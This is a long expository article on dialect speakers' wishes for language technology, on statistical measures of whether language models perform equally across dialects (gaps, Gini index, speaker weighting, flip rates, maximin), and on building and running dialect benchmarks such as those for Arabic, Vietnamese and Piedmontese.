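Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed speakers of German dialects, including Low German, about language technology. They ran an online questionnaire for three weeks in autumn 2023 and analysed the answers of 327 people, of whom 72% spoke a dialect from Germany, 14% one from Switzerland and 6% one from Austria. Respondents rated the usefulness of various tools, most of which did not exist for these dialects, on a five-point scale.

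More respondents wanted tools to understand dialect than to reply in it. For voice assistants, 71% thought it would be useful if the assistant understood dialect, and 48% if it answered in dialect. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Some worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong, which is a reasonable fear because speakers of English varieties took some model replies as mockery.

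Two thirds of the respondents write in dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, but 65% oppose a standard spelling and 59% oppose a spellchecker. Some said a spellchecker would replace their village's words and sounds with someone else's. A chatbot that writes dialect has the same problem, since it has to choose one spelling and one local form.

Groups differed in what they wanted, however. Among the Swiss, 87% wanted voice assistants that understand dialect. Speakers of Low German, which has several proposed spelling systems and a shrinking number of speakers, were more interested than other Germans and Austrians in chatbots that reply in dialect. People who work to preserve their dialect were more enthusiastic about nearly all the tools. They made up 35% of the sample because the researchers recruited partly through heritage societies, but leaving them out hardly changed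 the ranking of the tools.

Nearly all German dialect speakers also speak standard German, so they have little trouble with a standard reply. That is less true in the Arab world. *AL-QASIDA* points out that a chatbot that answers only in Modern Standard Arabic mostly benefits the educated. A survey in Cairo or Casablanca might therefore find more demand for replies in dialect, and the German percentages can't be assumed to apply there.

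Blaschke and colleagues also review older surveys, which show how much communities differ. In a 2022 survey of 37 creole speakers, those who were also fluent in the local prestige language were less interested in creole tools. More speakers of Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian wanted spellcheckers than did not, the opposite of the German result. These surveys asked mainly about translation, spelling and speech software rather than chatbots.

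A developer therefore has three separate goals: understanding dialect, judging its writers fairly and replying in it. A chatbot that understands Bavarian and answers in standard German would meet the more common wish among the German speakers surveyed. It would not serve a Low German speaker who hopes that technology will help keep the language alive, which is why *DiaLLM* argues for dialect replies as an option rather than a default. The need for fair judgement doesn't depend on these preferences, since a job applicant may never learn that a model read the application and so can't choose a variety with that in mind. Platzgummer and colleagues regard the question of whether models should handle dialects as more political than technical, and the disagreement among speakers supports that view where replies are concerned.

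Evidence on how people use dialect with existing chatbots is thinner and mostly indirect. In the German survey, 57% said they write text messages in dialect, but those people may still write to ChatGPT in standard German, especially after a few poor replies. The survey asked whether tools would be useful and deliberately did not ask whether people would use them. Only 14% of respondents knew of any tool that catered to their dialect. Companies that run chatbots could learn more from their logs, for example by counting how many conversations begin in dialect and how many of those switch to the standard after the first answer.

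## How to measure equal performance

A dialect test gives a separate accuracy score for each variety. To call a model's performance equal or unequal, researchers have to reduce those scores to one or two numbers, and the usual methods can rank the same models in opposite orders. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) uses the strictest definition, written for languages rather than dialects, in which a model is fair if its *loss*, the penalty for wrong predictions, has zero variance across languages. Hardly any real model will meet that exactly, so in practice it is more useful to measure how far a model falls short.

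### Gaps and the chance level

Altakrori and colleagues translated exam questions into Arabic dialects. The 19 open models they tested scored on average 51.9% in Standard Arabic, 49.8% in Emirati, 48.9% in Egyptian, 48.2% in Saudi, 46.6% in Syrian and 45.0% in Moroccan. The table uses these scores as a worked example, where S(u) is the score in the reference variety (here Standard Arabic), S(v) is the score in a dialect or the average over several, and c is the chance level of 25%.

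| Measure | Formula | Five dialects (average 47.7%) | Moroccan alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | S(u) − S(v) | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Relative gap | (S(u) − S(v)) / S(u) | 8.1% | 13.3% |
| Chance-corrected gap | (S(u) − S(v)) / (S(u) − c) | 15.6% | 25.7% |

The chance correction assumes that a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. If it answers a share k without guessing, its expected score is k + (1 − k) × 0.25, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. Under this assumption, the average model would answer 35.9% of the questions without guessing in Standard Arabic and 30.3% in the dialects, a relative drop of 15.6%. This figure is rough because real models can often rule out one or two options before guessing. But the ordinary relative gap understates the loss on a four-option test, because random guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right.

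Kawasaki used the same idea to score the Spanish vocabulary test. If J is the overlap between the words a model chose and the right words, the corrected score is

(J − E[J]) / (1 − E[J])

where E[J] is the overlap expected from choosing at random. With s right words, t chosen words and N words on the list, E[J] is about st / (N(s + t) − st). For a model that picks two words out of six when one is right, that is 2 / (6 × 3 − 2) = 0.125.

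Before the correction, the country scores of eight of the ten models correlated significantly with those of the guessing rule, and afterwards only three did. For GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, a strong positive correlation largely disappeared, so some of the variation in their scores between countries probably came from how easy the questions were to guess. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the correlation reversed, so the correction does not remove the link with guessing in every model. Kawasaki also raised negative scores to zero, which is probably why the guessing rule still averaged 0.137 rather than about 0.

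Chance-corrected gaps become unstable when a model barely beats chance, because the denominator is then tiny. Calculating the gap separately for each of the 19 Arabic models gives an average of about 18% instead of 15.6%. Qwen3 4B has a gap of 58%.

### Spread

Calculating a gap requires a reference variety, and for Spanish or Portuguese the choice may not be obvious. Measures of spread, such as the *standard deviation*, treat all varieties alike. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the six Arabic scores, including the one for Standard Arabic, it is 2.2 points.

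Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, object that the standard deviation depends on the scale of the scores, has no upper bound and reacts strongly to outliers. They propose the *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single language has all the performance. With the n scores sorted from lowest (y₁) to highest (yₙ), it is

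G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × Σ (n + 1 − i) yᵢ / Σ yᵢ]

The lowest score gets the largest multiplier. For the Arabic example, the weighted sum is 6 × 45.0 + 5 × 46.6 + 4 × 48.2 + 3 × 48.9 + 2 × 49.8 + 51.9 = 994.0, and the plain sum is 290.4. So G = (7 − 2 × 994.0 / 290.4) / 6 = 0.026. Two varieties drawn at random therefore differ by about 2.5 points on average, which is twice G times the mean score.

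Khanuja and colleagues list properties in favor of the index, but some of them suit incomes better than test scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so a model that scores 10% on one dialect and 9% on another gets the same index as one that scores 100% and 90%. Adding the same number to every score lowers the index. Random guessing on a four-option test earns 25 points on average, and subtracting those points from the Arabic scores doubles the index to 0.053.

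A larger problem is how to treat varieties that have no test. Khanuja and colleagues counted untested languages as zero, and their models for 23 languages of India had an average Gini index of about 0.77. When they counted only the tested languages, it was about 0.05. If k of n languages have a test and the model does equally well in those k, the formula reduces to

G = 1 − k/n

The inference task had tests in three of the 23 languages, so missing tests alone would give an index of 1 − 3/23 = 0.87. The measured index was 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the model and its training, which means it almost entirely reflected the missing tests.

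Khanuja and colleagues counted untested languages as zero, which affected one of their conclusions. On finding names in text, one model averaged 68.0 and another 77.6, but their Gini indexes were nearly the same, at 0.60 and 0.59. Khanuja and colleagues concluded that no model had yet dealt with the disparity between languages. Among the tested languages, however, the index was 0.084 for the first model and 0.047 for the second. Counting untested languages as zero may encourage people to build tests, but a model's actual score in an untested dialect is unknown.

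### Weights for varieties

An average over varieties also needs weights. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a formula that covers the main choices. The *utility* u of a system in a language is its score divided by the best possible score, usually that of people. The global measure is

M = Σ d × u, with d = n^τ / Σ n^τ

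where n is the number of speakers. The exponent τ sets how much the number of speakers matters. With τ = 1, every speaker counts equally, and with τ = 0, every language does.

The choice of τ changes which languages take priority. With τ = 1, which counts every speaker equally, Blasi and colleagues found that the most useful languages to improve included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which systems already handle fairly well. With τ = 0, which counts every language equally, they were languages of small communities such as Warlpiri and North Sami. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applied both weightings to 6,671 languages. On finding names in text, systems scored 0.449 with τ = 1 and 0.007 with τ = 0. To rank under-served languages, the paper used τ = 0.4, a compromise it did not derive from any principle.

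For the Arabic dialects, suppose there are 100 million speakers of Egyptian, 40 million of Moroccan, 30 million of Saudi, 20 million of Syrian and 10 million of Emirati. These are invented round numbers. The speaker-weighted average is then

0.50 × 48.9 + 0.20 × 45.0 + 0.15 × 48.2 + 0.10 × 46.6 + 0.05 × 49.8 = 47.8

The speaker-weighted average is almost the same as the equal-weight average of 47.7, but the two create different incentives. A 2-point improvement in Egyptian adds 1.0 to the speaker-weighted average, while the same improvement in Moroccan adds 0.4, even though Moroccan has the lowest score. Either improvement adds 0.4 to the equal-weight average.

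An equal-weight average depends on how finely the test divides a language. If the Emirati test were split into four Gulf dialects, all scoring 49.8%, the average would rise to 48.5% and the gap would shrink from 4.2 points to 3.4, although no model had changed. *UniMax* (2023), which deals with how much training text each language should get, similarly questions whether a language is the right unit to equalise over.

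Faisal and colleagues warn that a speaker-weighted average can hide gaps between varieties, while an equal-weight average can hide a few extreme scores. They therefore report both averages for every cluster of varieties, along with the minimum and the standard deviation.

### Flips

None of these measures shows whether a model gives the same person the same answer in both varieties. For that, researchers need the answers to individual questions. The *harmful flip rate* that Tran and colleagues used for Vietnamese is

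h = (questions right in the standard and wrong in the dialect) / (all questions)

A harmful flip is a question that a model answers correctly in the standard variety but incorrectly in the dialect, and a helpful flip is the reverse. The two offset each other in the accuracy gap, so a model with no flips and a model with 10% of each both have a gap of zero, though the second is much less reliable. The published Arabic averages only show that the harmful flip rate, h, is between 4.2% and 51.9%. Comparing h between models is also difficult, because a model that gets every question wrong in the standard variety has no correct answers to lose, so its h is zero.

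### The same models in different orders

The table shows the measures for six of the Arabic models. The last column is the standard deviation over Standard Arabic and the five dialects.

| Model | Standard (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap | Chance-corrected gap | Lowest dialect (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 70.7 | 3.5 | 5% | 8% | 65.0 | 1.9 |
| Nile-Chat 12B | 63.8 | 3.9 | 6% | 10% | 55.8 | 2.6 |
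| Falcon-H1 7B | 62.4 | 5.2 | 8% | 14% | 52.6 | 3.1 |
| ALLaM 7B | 60.3 | 4.3 | 7% | 12% | 53.4 | 2.2 |
| ar-stablelm 1.6B | 37.3 | 1.1 | 3% | 9% | 35.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.2 | 3.6 | 12% | 58% | 26.6 | 1.6 |

Ar-stablelm is the fairest model by the gap in points, but it gets almost two thirds of the questions wrong in every variety. Qwen3 4B and Jais 2 70B have similar gaps of 3.6 and 3.5 points. After the chance correction, Qwen3 has by far the largest gap, because it scored only slightly above chance in Standard Arabic and lost more than half of that margin in the dialects. Ar-stablelm also loses its lead, with a corrected gap of 9% compared with 8% for Jais 2 70B.

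Weak models have small gaps because they have few points to lose. In the extreme case, the small Qwen model scored 33%, the chance level, on every version of the Vietnamese inference task. Its gap of zero gives no information about how well it handles dialects. The chance-corrected gap is appropriately undefined, since it is 0 divided by 0 or close to it. Researchers can avoid this *floor effect* by leaving out models that do not clearly beat chance in the reference variety.

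Very high scores can hide differences between dialects, which is called a *ceiling effect*. GPT-4o scored 94% on the Vietnamese multiple-choice questions in the standard form and in five of the six regional forms, and 93% in the sixth. These questions were too easy to show whether dialect affects its performance. On the harder inference questions, it scored 74% in the standard form and between 69% and 76% in the regional forms.

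Near the ceiling, some researchers compare errors instead of right answers, using the ratio

(100 − S(v)) / (100 − S(u))

If a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 98% for people who write the standard variety and from 50% to 96% for dialect speakers, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. But dialect speakers, who used to get wrong answers 1.25 times as often as the other group, now get them twice as often.

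Different measures of the gap give different pictures of Jais 2. From the smaller model to the larger, the gap narrows only from 3.7 points to 3.5. The relative gap falls from 6.3% to 5.0%, which looks like clear progress, but the excess of errors in dialect grows from 9% to 12%. The gap in points, which hardly changed, is the easiest for a user to interpret because it is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions.

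### Equal scores for every variety

Jais 2 70B scores higher than each of the 19 original models in Standard Arabic and all five dialects, so any Arabic speaker would be better off with it. Economists call this *Pareto dominance*, and choosing the better model in such cases requires no theory of fairness. When no model dominates, the choice depends on why equal performance matters.

The most literal goal is the same score in every dialect. The case for it is strong where a parallel test exists, because the questions are the same and nobody chooses the dialect they grow up with. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) relates this to the philosophical distinction between luck and desert. A language that happens to resemble a well-resourced one gets better results by luck, and on this view luck should not decide how well people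 are served. For example, it is a matter of luck that Moroccan Arabic shares fewer words with Standard Arabic than Emirati does.

A more lenient view accepts differences that come from the amount of training data. This is hard to defend for dialects, because schools and publishers produced the data in the standard variety and Moroccan speakers had little say in it.

The problem with aiming for equal scores is *levelling down*, or closing a gap by lowering the higher score. Choudhury and Deshpande point out that equal accuracy is a constraint rather than an objective, and that insisting on it may lead developers to pick a worse model. If the average Arabic model's score on Standard Arabic fell to 47.7%, the average gap would be zero. The standard deviation would fall from 2.2 points to 1.6 and the Gini index from 0.026 to 0.018, but dialect speakers would get no more right answers. A simple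 safeguard is to count a narrower gap as progress only if no variety's score has fallen.

### The highest floor

Choudhury and Deshpande favour choosing the model whose lowest score is highest, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. This rule avoids levelling down, because making a model worse on the standard variety never raises its lowest score.

The model with the highest average score sometimes doesn't have the highest minimum score. In part-of-speech labelling, XLM-R averaged 72.6 across languages and MMTE averaged 72.3, but XLM-R's lowest score for any language was 15.9, while MMTE's was 43.1.

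Their argument for using the minimum score across languages rests on several conditions. A model that does at least as well in every language is better. The ranking of models should not change if the languages are relabeled or if every score is rescaled in the same way. If two models differ in only two languages, the one whose two scores lie between the other's is better. Together with a technical assumption about the range of available models, these conditions imply that the best model has the highest minimum score.

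The conclusion depends mostly on the last condition, which is stronger than it sounds. Under this condition, scores of 50.1 and 60 rank above scores of 50 and 80, so a gain of 0.1 points in one variety outweighs a loss of 20 points in the other. Anyone who finds that unreasonable can reject the condition, and then the conclusion no longer follows.

A second argument in the same paper is that a careful developer who doesn't know the right weights for an average might plan for the worst possible ones. Those weights put everything on the lowest-scoring variety, so the developer should again maximise the minimum score. This argument suits dialects because they often lack reliable speaker counts.

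In the Arabic example, Falcon-H1 7B beats ALLaM 7B in Standard Arabic and in four of the five dialects, including by 2.5 points in Egyptian. ALLaM wins only in Moroccan, by 0.8 points, or about 25 of the 3,135 questions. ALLaM ranks first on the minimum, the gap and the standard deviation, while Falcon ranks first on both averages. The minimum seems to be the wrong measure here, because it favors ALLaM for about 25 questions in one dialect despite Falcon's larger gains in all the others.

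The minimum is also the measure most affected by a faulty test. One poor translation or wrong answer key can decide the ranking, so Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining outliers before using the minimum. Chance also tends to lower it. If a model's true score were 80% in each of 12 dialects and each dialect had its own 100 questions, the lowest measured score would typically be about 74%. A parallel test reduces this problem because the same hard questions lower the score in every dialect.

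### The most benefit for the most speakers

The argument for weighting each dialect's score by its number of speakers is that this counts every speaker equally. One more correct answer per hundred questions helps ten times as many people when a dialect has 100 million speakers as when it has 10 million. A developer with limited money could reasonably start with the larger group, even if its score is already higher.

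But small groups can have little effect on a speaker-weighted average. With the invented Arabic weights, suppose a model's score for Emirati, which has 10 million speakers, dropped from 49.8% to 25%, no better than guessing. The average would fall by only 0.05 × 24.8 = 1.24 points, and a gain of 2.5 points in Egyptian would bring it back to where it was.

The weights are uncertain in a diglossic community. Most Egyptians who went to school can write both Egyptian and Standard Arabic, and a speaker count does not show which one they type to a chatbot. Choudhury and Deshpande add that test accuracy does not fully measure the benefit to users, since speakers of some languages may need a predictive keyboard far more than a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021 they knew of no study that had used a weighted average to compare multilingual models, presumably because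 weights are hard to justify.

### Parity with human speakers

The remaining option compares the model with people who speak each variety. If H(v) is the score of speakers of variety v on its own test, the shortfall is

H(v) − S(v)

and a model treats two varieties equally if its shortfall is the same in both. The Chinese test of regional words shows the advantage: most of GPT-5.1's 9.1-point drop on Malaysian questions disappeared once the researchers took into account that Malaysians also found theirs harder.

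The Arabic exam test has no such baseline. If educated speakers scored 80% on the standard version and 75% on the Moroccan one, the model would fall short of them by 28.1 and 30.0 points. Only 1.9 points of the 6.9-point Moroccan gap would remain, and the other 5 points would probably come from harder wording or translation errors. Without a baseline, readers may blame the model for the full 6.9 points.

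Many studies use the same human score for every language, so they can't adjust for differences in difficulty between the tests. Khanuja and colleagues divided model scores by a human score of 92.8 for inference in English, Hindi and Urdu, so a harder test in Urdu would still look like a failure of the model.

Parity with people has two weaknesses as a goal, though. Speakers of one variety may score lower because they had less schooling, and a model that matched their scores would give them less accurate answers. A model can also outscore people in every variety and still perform unequally. If speakers score 70% on both versions of a test while the model scores 95% in the standard and 80% in the dialect, dialect speakers get four times as many wrong answers from the model. A human baseline is therefore most useful for checking whether the questions are equally hard in each variety.

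## How to build and run a benchmark of progress

A benchmark meant to track progress needs correct translations and answer keys, because errors in either lower a score even if the model is good. It also needs people who will still be running it in five years, but most dialect tests described so far come from one paper each.

### Five ways to write the questions

Researchers have used five methods to put test questions into dialect, and the cheap methods usually produce the least natural text. The table compares them, with examples from earlier sections.

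| Method | Cost | Authenticity | Comparability with the standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules (Multi-VALUE) | almost nothing once someone has written the rules | low: changes grammar but not vocabulary, and uses rare features too often | high, though some questions stay unchanged |
| Generation by a model (*EnDive*, *Trans-EnV*) | low, plus speakers' time for spot checks | good in some dialects and poor in others | fair: rewrites can change the meaning unnoticed |
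| Machine translation corrected by people (AraDiCE, *Global PIQA*) | medium | medium: correctors tend to keep the draft's wording | high, unless correctors miss errors |
| Rewriting by speakers (ReDial, VialectBench) | high | good, but writers stay close to the original | high, apart from some loss of meaning |
| Writing from scratch by speakers (RegioZH) | highest | highest | none without a human baseline |

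The more freely speakers write, the closer their questions are to what people would really say, but the less certain it is that they are still asking the same question. A parallel test and a regional-knowledge test therefore need different methods.

Published costs are rare, but *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (Vico and Libovický, 2026) reports how long volunteers took to work in Piedmontese, an endangered Romance language of north-western Italy. Each volunteer answered background questions, translated one Italian sentence and reviewed somebody else's translation, which took about 7 minutes. Those who skipped the translation took about 3 minutes. If a rewrite takes 7 minutes and each of two reviews takes 3, then 1,000 short questions need about 217 hours of speakers' time per dialect. At $25.40 an hour, the starting rate for annotators in a 2026 study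 of English dialects, that would cost about $5,500. Exam questions with four answer options would take longer.

Volunteers cost less but are hard to find in large numbers. Vico and Libovický recruited through social media and word of mouth, and got 145 usable translations from 200 completed questionnaires. Most of the volunteers were between 20 and 30, although older people are more likely to speak Piedmontese. A project that pays its writers can choose them by age and town, which is not possible with an open call.

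### How good the dialect text is

Even trained native speakers often write dialect that other speakers find only partly convincing. Tran and colleagues used a trial round to select writers for the Vietnamese test VialectBench. To pass, writers had to keep the meaning in at least 90% of their rewrites and average at least 0.85 out of 1 for naturalness and for following the guidelines. Two reviewers then rated each of the 2,400 rewrites.

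| Criterion | Yes (%) | Partly (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 72.1 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Sounds authentic | 58.4 | 36.6 | 5.0 |
| Follows the guidelines | 76.2 | 22.3 | 1.5 |

The low figure for authenticity has at least two explanations. The writers started from a standard sentence, which probably pulled their wording toward it. The regions are also large, and a reviewer from one town may find phrasing from another odd. Because of this disagreement among speakers, even very careful writing would not bring the figure to 100%.

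Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, measured that disagreement for AAVE, three British dialects of English and, as a control, West Frisian, a language closely related to English. People adapted 1,000 prompts, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and cooking instructions, to each variety. Language models answered the prompts, and three native speakers judged each answer on six criteria, including whether it was in the right variety, made sense and followed the prompt. The agreement score is 1 when the three always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. The last column shows how often five models, judging the same answers, matched the speakers' majority verdict.

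| Variety | Agreement between speakers | Answers approved, Claude Opus 4.1 (%) | Answers approved, GPT-5 mini (%) | Accuracy of model judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | 0.98 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 83.7 |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 79.6 |
| Geordie (Newcastle) | 0.67 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 39.0 | 25.9 | 76.6 |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 58.3 | 29.3 | 55.5 |

Among the English dialects, the models judged least accurately where the speakers agreed least. Li and de Wynter argue that this limits the usefulness of text written by models, because a developer who wants thousands of Cornish examples has to filter them, and a model can't learn to filter by a standard that the speakers don't share. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen3 8B, as a judge. Training on the speakers' own verdicts raised its accuracy in Cornish English from 55.2% to 70.0%. Training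 that also used examples written and labelled by a model lowered it by 9.4 points. The same method helped in Yorkshire English and West Frisian, but it never beat training on the speakers' verdicts alone.

The model judges' high accuracy in the table for AAVE and Yorkshire English is not evidence that they can tell good dialect from bad. Speakers approved about 92% of all the answers in AAVE and 97% of those in Yorkshire English, so a judge that approved everything would have done better than the average model judge in both. With only five varieties and three speakers for each, the link between agreement and accuracy could also have other causes, such as how mixed the answers were in quality. The quality of generated text still has to be checked dialect by dialect, since Geordie and Yorkshire English are closely related but had very different results. Many of the complaints about the Cornish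 answers were that the model had used the wrong variety, such as the Celtic language also called Cornish.

### Unsettled spelling

Multiple-choice questions avoid most spelling problems in the model's answers, because the model only has to pick an option. When a model has to write dialect, the scorer needs a correct text to compare its output with, but in a dialect without a fixed spelling the same text can be written correctly in many ways.

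For the sentence "It is the biggest acquisition in eBay's history", a Piedmontese speaker wrote *A l'è la pi granda aquisission*, and Gemma 3 27B wrote *A l'é la pì gròssa acquisission*. Both are understandable, but almost every word differs. Vico and Libovický scored translations with chrF++, which counts matching runs of letters and words, and found that the Italian source sentences were closer to the speakers' Piedmontese than the models' translations were. A program that returned the Italian unchanged would therefore have outscored the models that translated it. Of the volunteers, 54% thought that Piedmontese has a standard spelling, but only 11% thought that people use it.

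The same difficulty affects speech recognition. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026), in *NADI 2026*, point out that Arabic dialect speakers can legitimately write one word in several ways, which makes transcriptions inconsistent and scores less reliable. In one of their tasks, two systems got about the same share of words wrong (50.29% and 50.42%), but one got 24.4% of the letters wrong and the other 30.6%, so the first system's mistakes were more often near misses. A talk announced for the 2026 workshop AbjadNLP describes the spelling of Moroccan Arabic as still highly variable despite several attempts to systematise it.

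A benchmark can reduce the damage by collecting reference answers from several speakers in their own spelling, counting a match with any of them, and having people rate a sample of the model's answers. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) reports that AMIYA, the 2026 competition on Arabic dialects, combined automatic scores with human judgements of fluency and of whether the system followed instructions. Each question could also be written in two spellings by different writers, and the difference between the two scores would show how much of a gap comes from spelling. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) tests directly whether models can recognise dialect spellings by giving them a Bavarian word and a German one and asking whether the two correspond.

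### Who keeps a benchmark running

*La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) shows how a community can organise testing without a large company. It opened in September 2024 as a public ranking of models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Thirteen research groups donated most of its 66 datasets through a public form or after a direct request, and the site credits each group with its logo and citation. Every dataset was written, annotated or revised by at least one native speaker. Just over half were originally written in the language they test, 38% are human translations from English, and 7% are machine translations that people reviewed in full.

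Anyone can submit an open model, and the system records the exact version so that others can repeat the test. The scores use the same kind of chance correction described under the measures of equality. By early 2025, Grandury and colleagues had tested 50 models on a publicly funded supercomputer in Barcelona, using 661 hours of computing and 583 kilowatt-hours of electricity. People were scarcer than computing time, and Grandury coordinated the project as a volunteer for six months before a university in Madrid began to support it.

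La Leaderboard is poorly suited to measuring gaps between varieties of Spanish. It includes Spanish from Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, but reports one average for Spanish. Grandury and colleagues estimate that less than a quarter of the Spanish datasets come from Latin America, where most Spanish speakers live. Different groups also donated different tests, so even separate averages for Mexico and Spain would compare results on different questions. Donated tests spread the work of building a leaderboard across groups, but measuring gaps would also require a parallel test with the same questions in each variety.

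An academic workshop can also run a benchmark. VarDial (2026), a yearly workshop on similar languages, varieties and dialects, held its thirteenth edition in Rabat in March 2026 with a record 44 research submissions. Each edition includes an evaluation campaign, in which organisers publish a task and teams submit systems and describe their methods in the proceedings. AMIYA was the 2026 task. The eight organisers work at universities in six countries, so the workshop does not depend on a single grant or laboratory.

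NADI, a competition on Arabic dialects, has run every year since 2020. Its history shows that such a series can last, but also why it is hard to measure progress with one.

| Year | Material | Tasks besides dialect identification | Teams that submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | text | none | 18 |
| 2021 | text | none | 8 |
| 2022 | text | recognising sentiment | 21 |
| 2023 | text | translation into Standard Arabic | 18 |
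| 2024 | text | translation, rating how dialectal a text is | 12 |
| 2025 | speech | speech recognition, restoring vowel marks | 8 |
| 2026 | speech | speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation into English, extracting requests from speech | 21 |

Only dialect identification appears in all seven editions, and it moved from text to speech in 2025, so its 2020 and 2026 scores can't be compared. The organisers had good reasons to change the tasks, since a competition needs new problems to attract teams, but measuring progress requires keeping some part of the benchmark the same.

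The 21 teams in 2026 were mostly universities, small firms and independent researchers, and none came from a company that makes a leading chatbot. They built systems for the competition. Competitions like these measure what specialists can achieve with dialect data, while most people use whatever chatbot is on their phone. Organisers of a benchmark for chatbots would have to run the commercial models themselves. Competitions are becoming more common, however, and *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026) reports on the first one for translation involving Arabic dialects, which covered 13 varieties.

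In a third approach, Faisal and colleagues built DIALECTBENCH by pooling existing datasets, most of them unchanged, and released the code, data and a website. Other researchers have since borrowed parts of it, as *DiaLLM* did for English, and it remains a standard reference for dialect coverage. In 2026, Platzgummer and colleagues still described it as the first broad benchmark for non-standard varieties, but noted that it has only two of the five major Kurdish varieties and no separate entry for South Tyrolean. The results in the original paper stop at Mistral 7B. *Global PIQA*, the closest thing to a successor, has different authors and questions, so scores on the two benchmarks can't be combined to track progress over time.

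### What developers report

Companies that release a major model usually publish a *system card*, a document about its abilities and risks. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in five African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba) and compared the results with English. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 included multilingual tasks. *Section 6*, a set of notes on the card for the company's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a single figure of 92.67% for exam questions in 14 languages other than English.

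Scores like these can at most show a gap between languages. An average over 14 languages could stay the same while a model got better in Standard Arabic and worse in Moroccan. Platzgummer and colleagues propose that governments require developers to report a dialect gap, or reward them for doing so. They define that gap against English, so it can shrink while the difference between a model's Moroccan and Standard Arabic scores stays the same. A rule meant to reveal gaps within a language would have to require developers to report scores on the same questions in the standard variety and in each dialect.

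### A layout for one language

Suppose a university group and several speakers' associations want to track progress in Arabic. They could start with Standard Arabic and the dialects of six places: Cairo, Upper Egypt, Casablanca, Damascus, Riyadh and Baghdad. These labels are more accurate than country names, because "Egyptian" usually means the dialect of Cairo.

A panel of linguists and paid speakers of each dialect would decide which varieties to include. It could require that people use the variety in everyday written messages, that enough speakers are willing to write and review, and that they want the test. It should not require an entry in the international list of language codes. Platzgummer and colleagues show that this list acts as a gatekeeper, since software catalogues skip varieties without a code. Any association could nominate another dialect through an open form, as research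 groups did for La Leaderboard. Developers could advise the panel but not vote.

The parallel part would have 1,200 questions on everyday and school subjects. Most should be written in Arabic first, because about 28% of the questions in MMLU, an English benchmark, require knowledge of Western cultures, as Platzgummer and colleagues report. Some should be written in a dialect first and then translated into Standard Arabic, so that the dialect version is not always a copy of a polished standard original. Speakers of each dialect would write its versions, and other people would write a second Standard Arabic version of each question to control for the effect of rewording. No writer should produce more than about a tenth of a dialect's questions, so that one person's habits don't have too much influence on its score.

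The regional-knowledge part would have 300 questions per place, which local speakers write from scratch about words and customs.

### How many questions a 3-point gap needs

Three points is about the size of the gap that GPT-5.5 still had in AAVE. A parallel test can detect it with fewer questions than one might expect, because only the prediction flips matter. Let h be the share of harmful flips and g the share of helpful ones. Then

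gap d = h − g, and total flips f = h + g

With n questions, the chance error in the measured gap (its standard error) is about √(f/n). To reach the usual level of significance, a gap has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. A gap that is exactly 1.96 standard errors wide would pass only half the time, because chance makes the measured gap too small as often as too large. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors wide, or 2.8 in all. So d = 2.8 × √(f/n), and therefore

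n = 7.84 × f / d²

About 9% of the answers flipped in the central Vietnamese dialects. With f = 0.09 and d = 0.03, n = 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 784 questions. The number depends heavily on how often answers flip:

| Answers that flip | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 436 |
| 9% | 784 |
| 15% | 1,307 |
| 20% | 1,742 |

VialectBench's 400 questions would therefore detect a 3-point gap only about half the time. If each variety had its own questions instead, the flips would be of no use, and the calculation would depend on the scores. For scores of 80% and 77%,

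n = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

questions in each variety, almost four times as many.

Testing six dialects creates six chances of finding a false gap. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by six, which replaces 1.96 with 2.64 and brings the total to about 1,210 questions, hence the choice of 1,200.

Detecting a change in a gap takes more questions than detecting the gap itself. Showing that a gap fell from 6 points to 3 between two models means comparing two measured gaps, each with its own chance error. If the two models' flips are unrelated, the number of questions needed doubles, from 784 to 1,568 for a single dialect. With 1,200 questions, the test would reliably detect only changes of about 3.4 points or more. A change of a point or two from one year to the next could easily be due to chance, and the organisers should say so next to the scores.

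The formula treats questions as independent, but a poor translator can spoil fifty of them in the same way. Adding questions doesn't help if the same person writes them. Commercial models also give different answers on different runs, so each question should be asked several times.

### Human baselines

Speakers would answer both parts of the benchmark. For the parallel part, each person could answer half the questions in the dialect and the other half in Standard Arabic. Because the same people would supply both baselines, a gap between the baselines would not come from differences in schooling between two groups. A question that people answer well in Standard Arabic but badly in the dialect probably has a translation error, and the panel can fix or remove it before testing any model.

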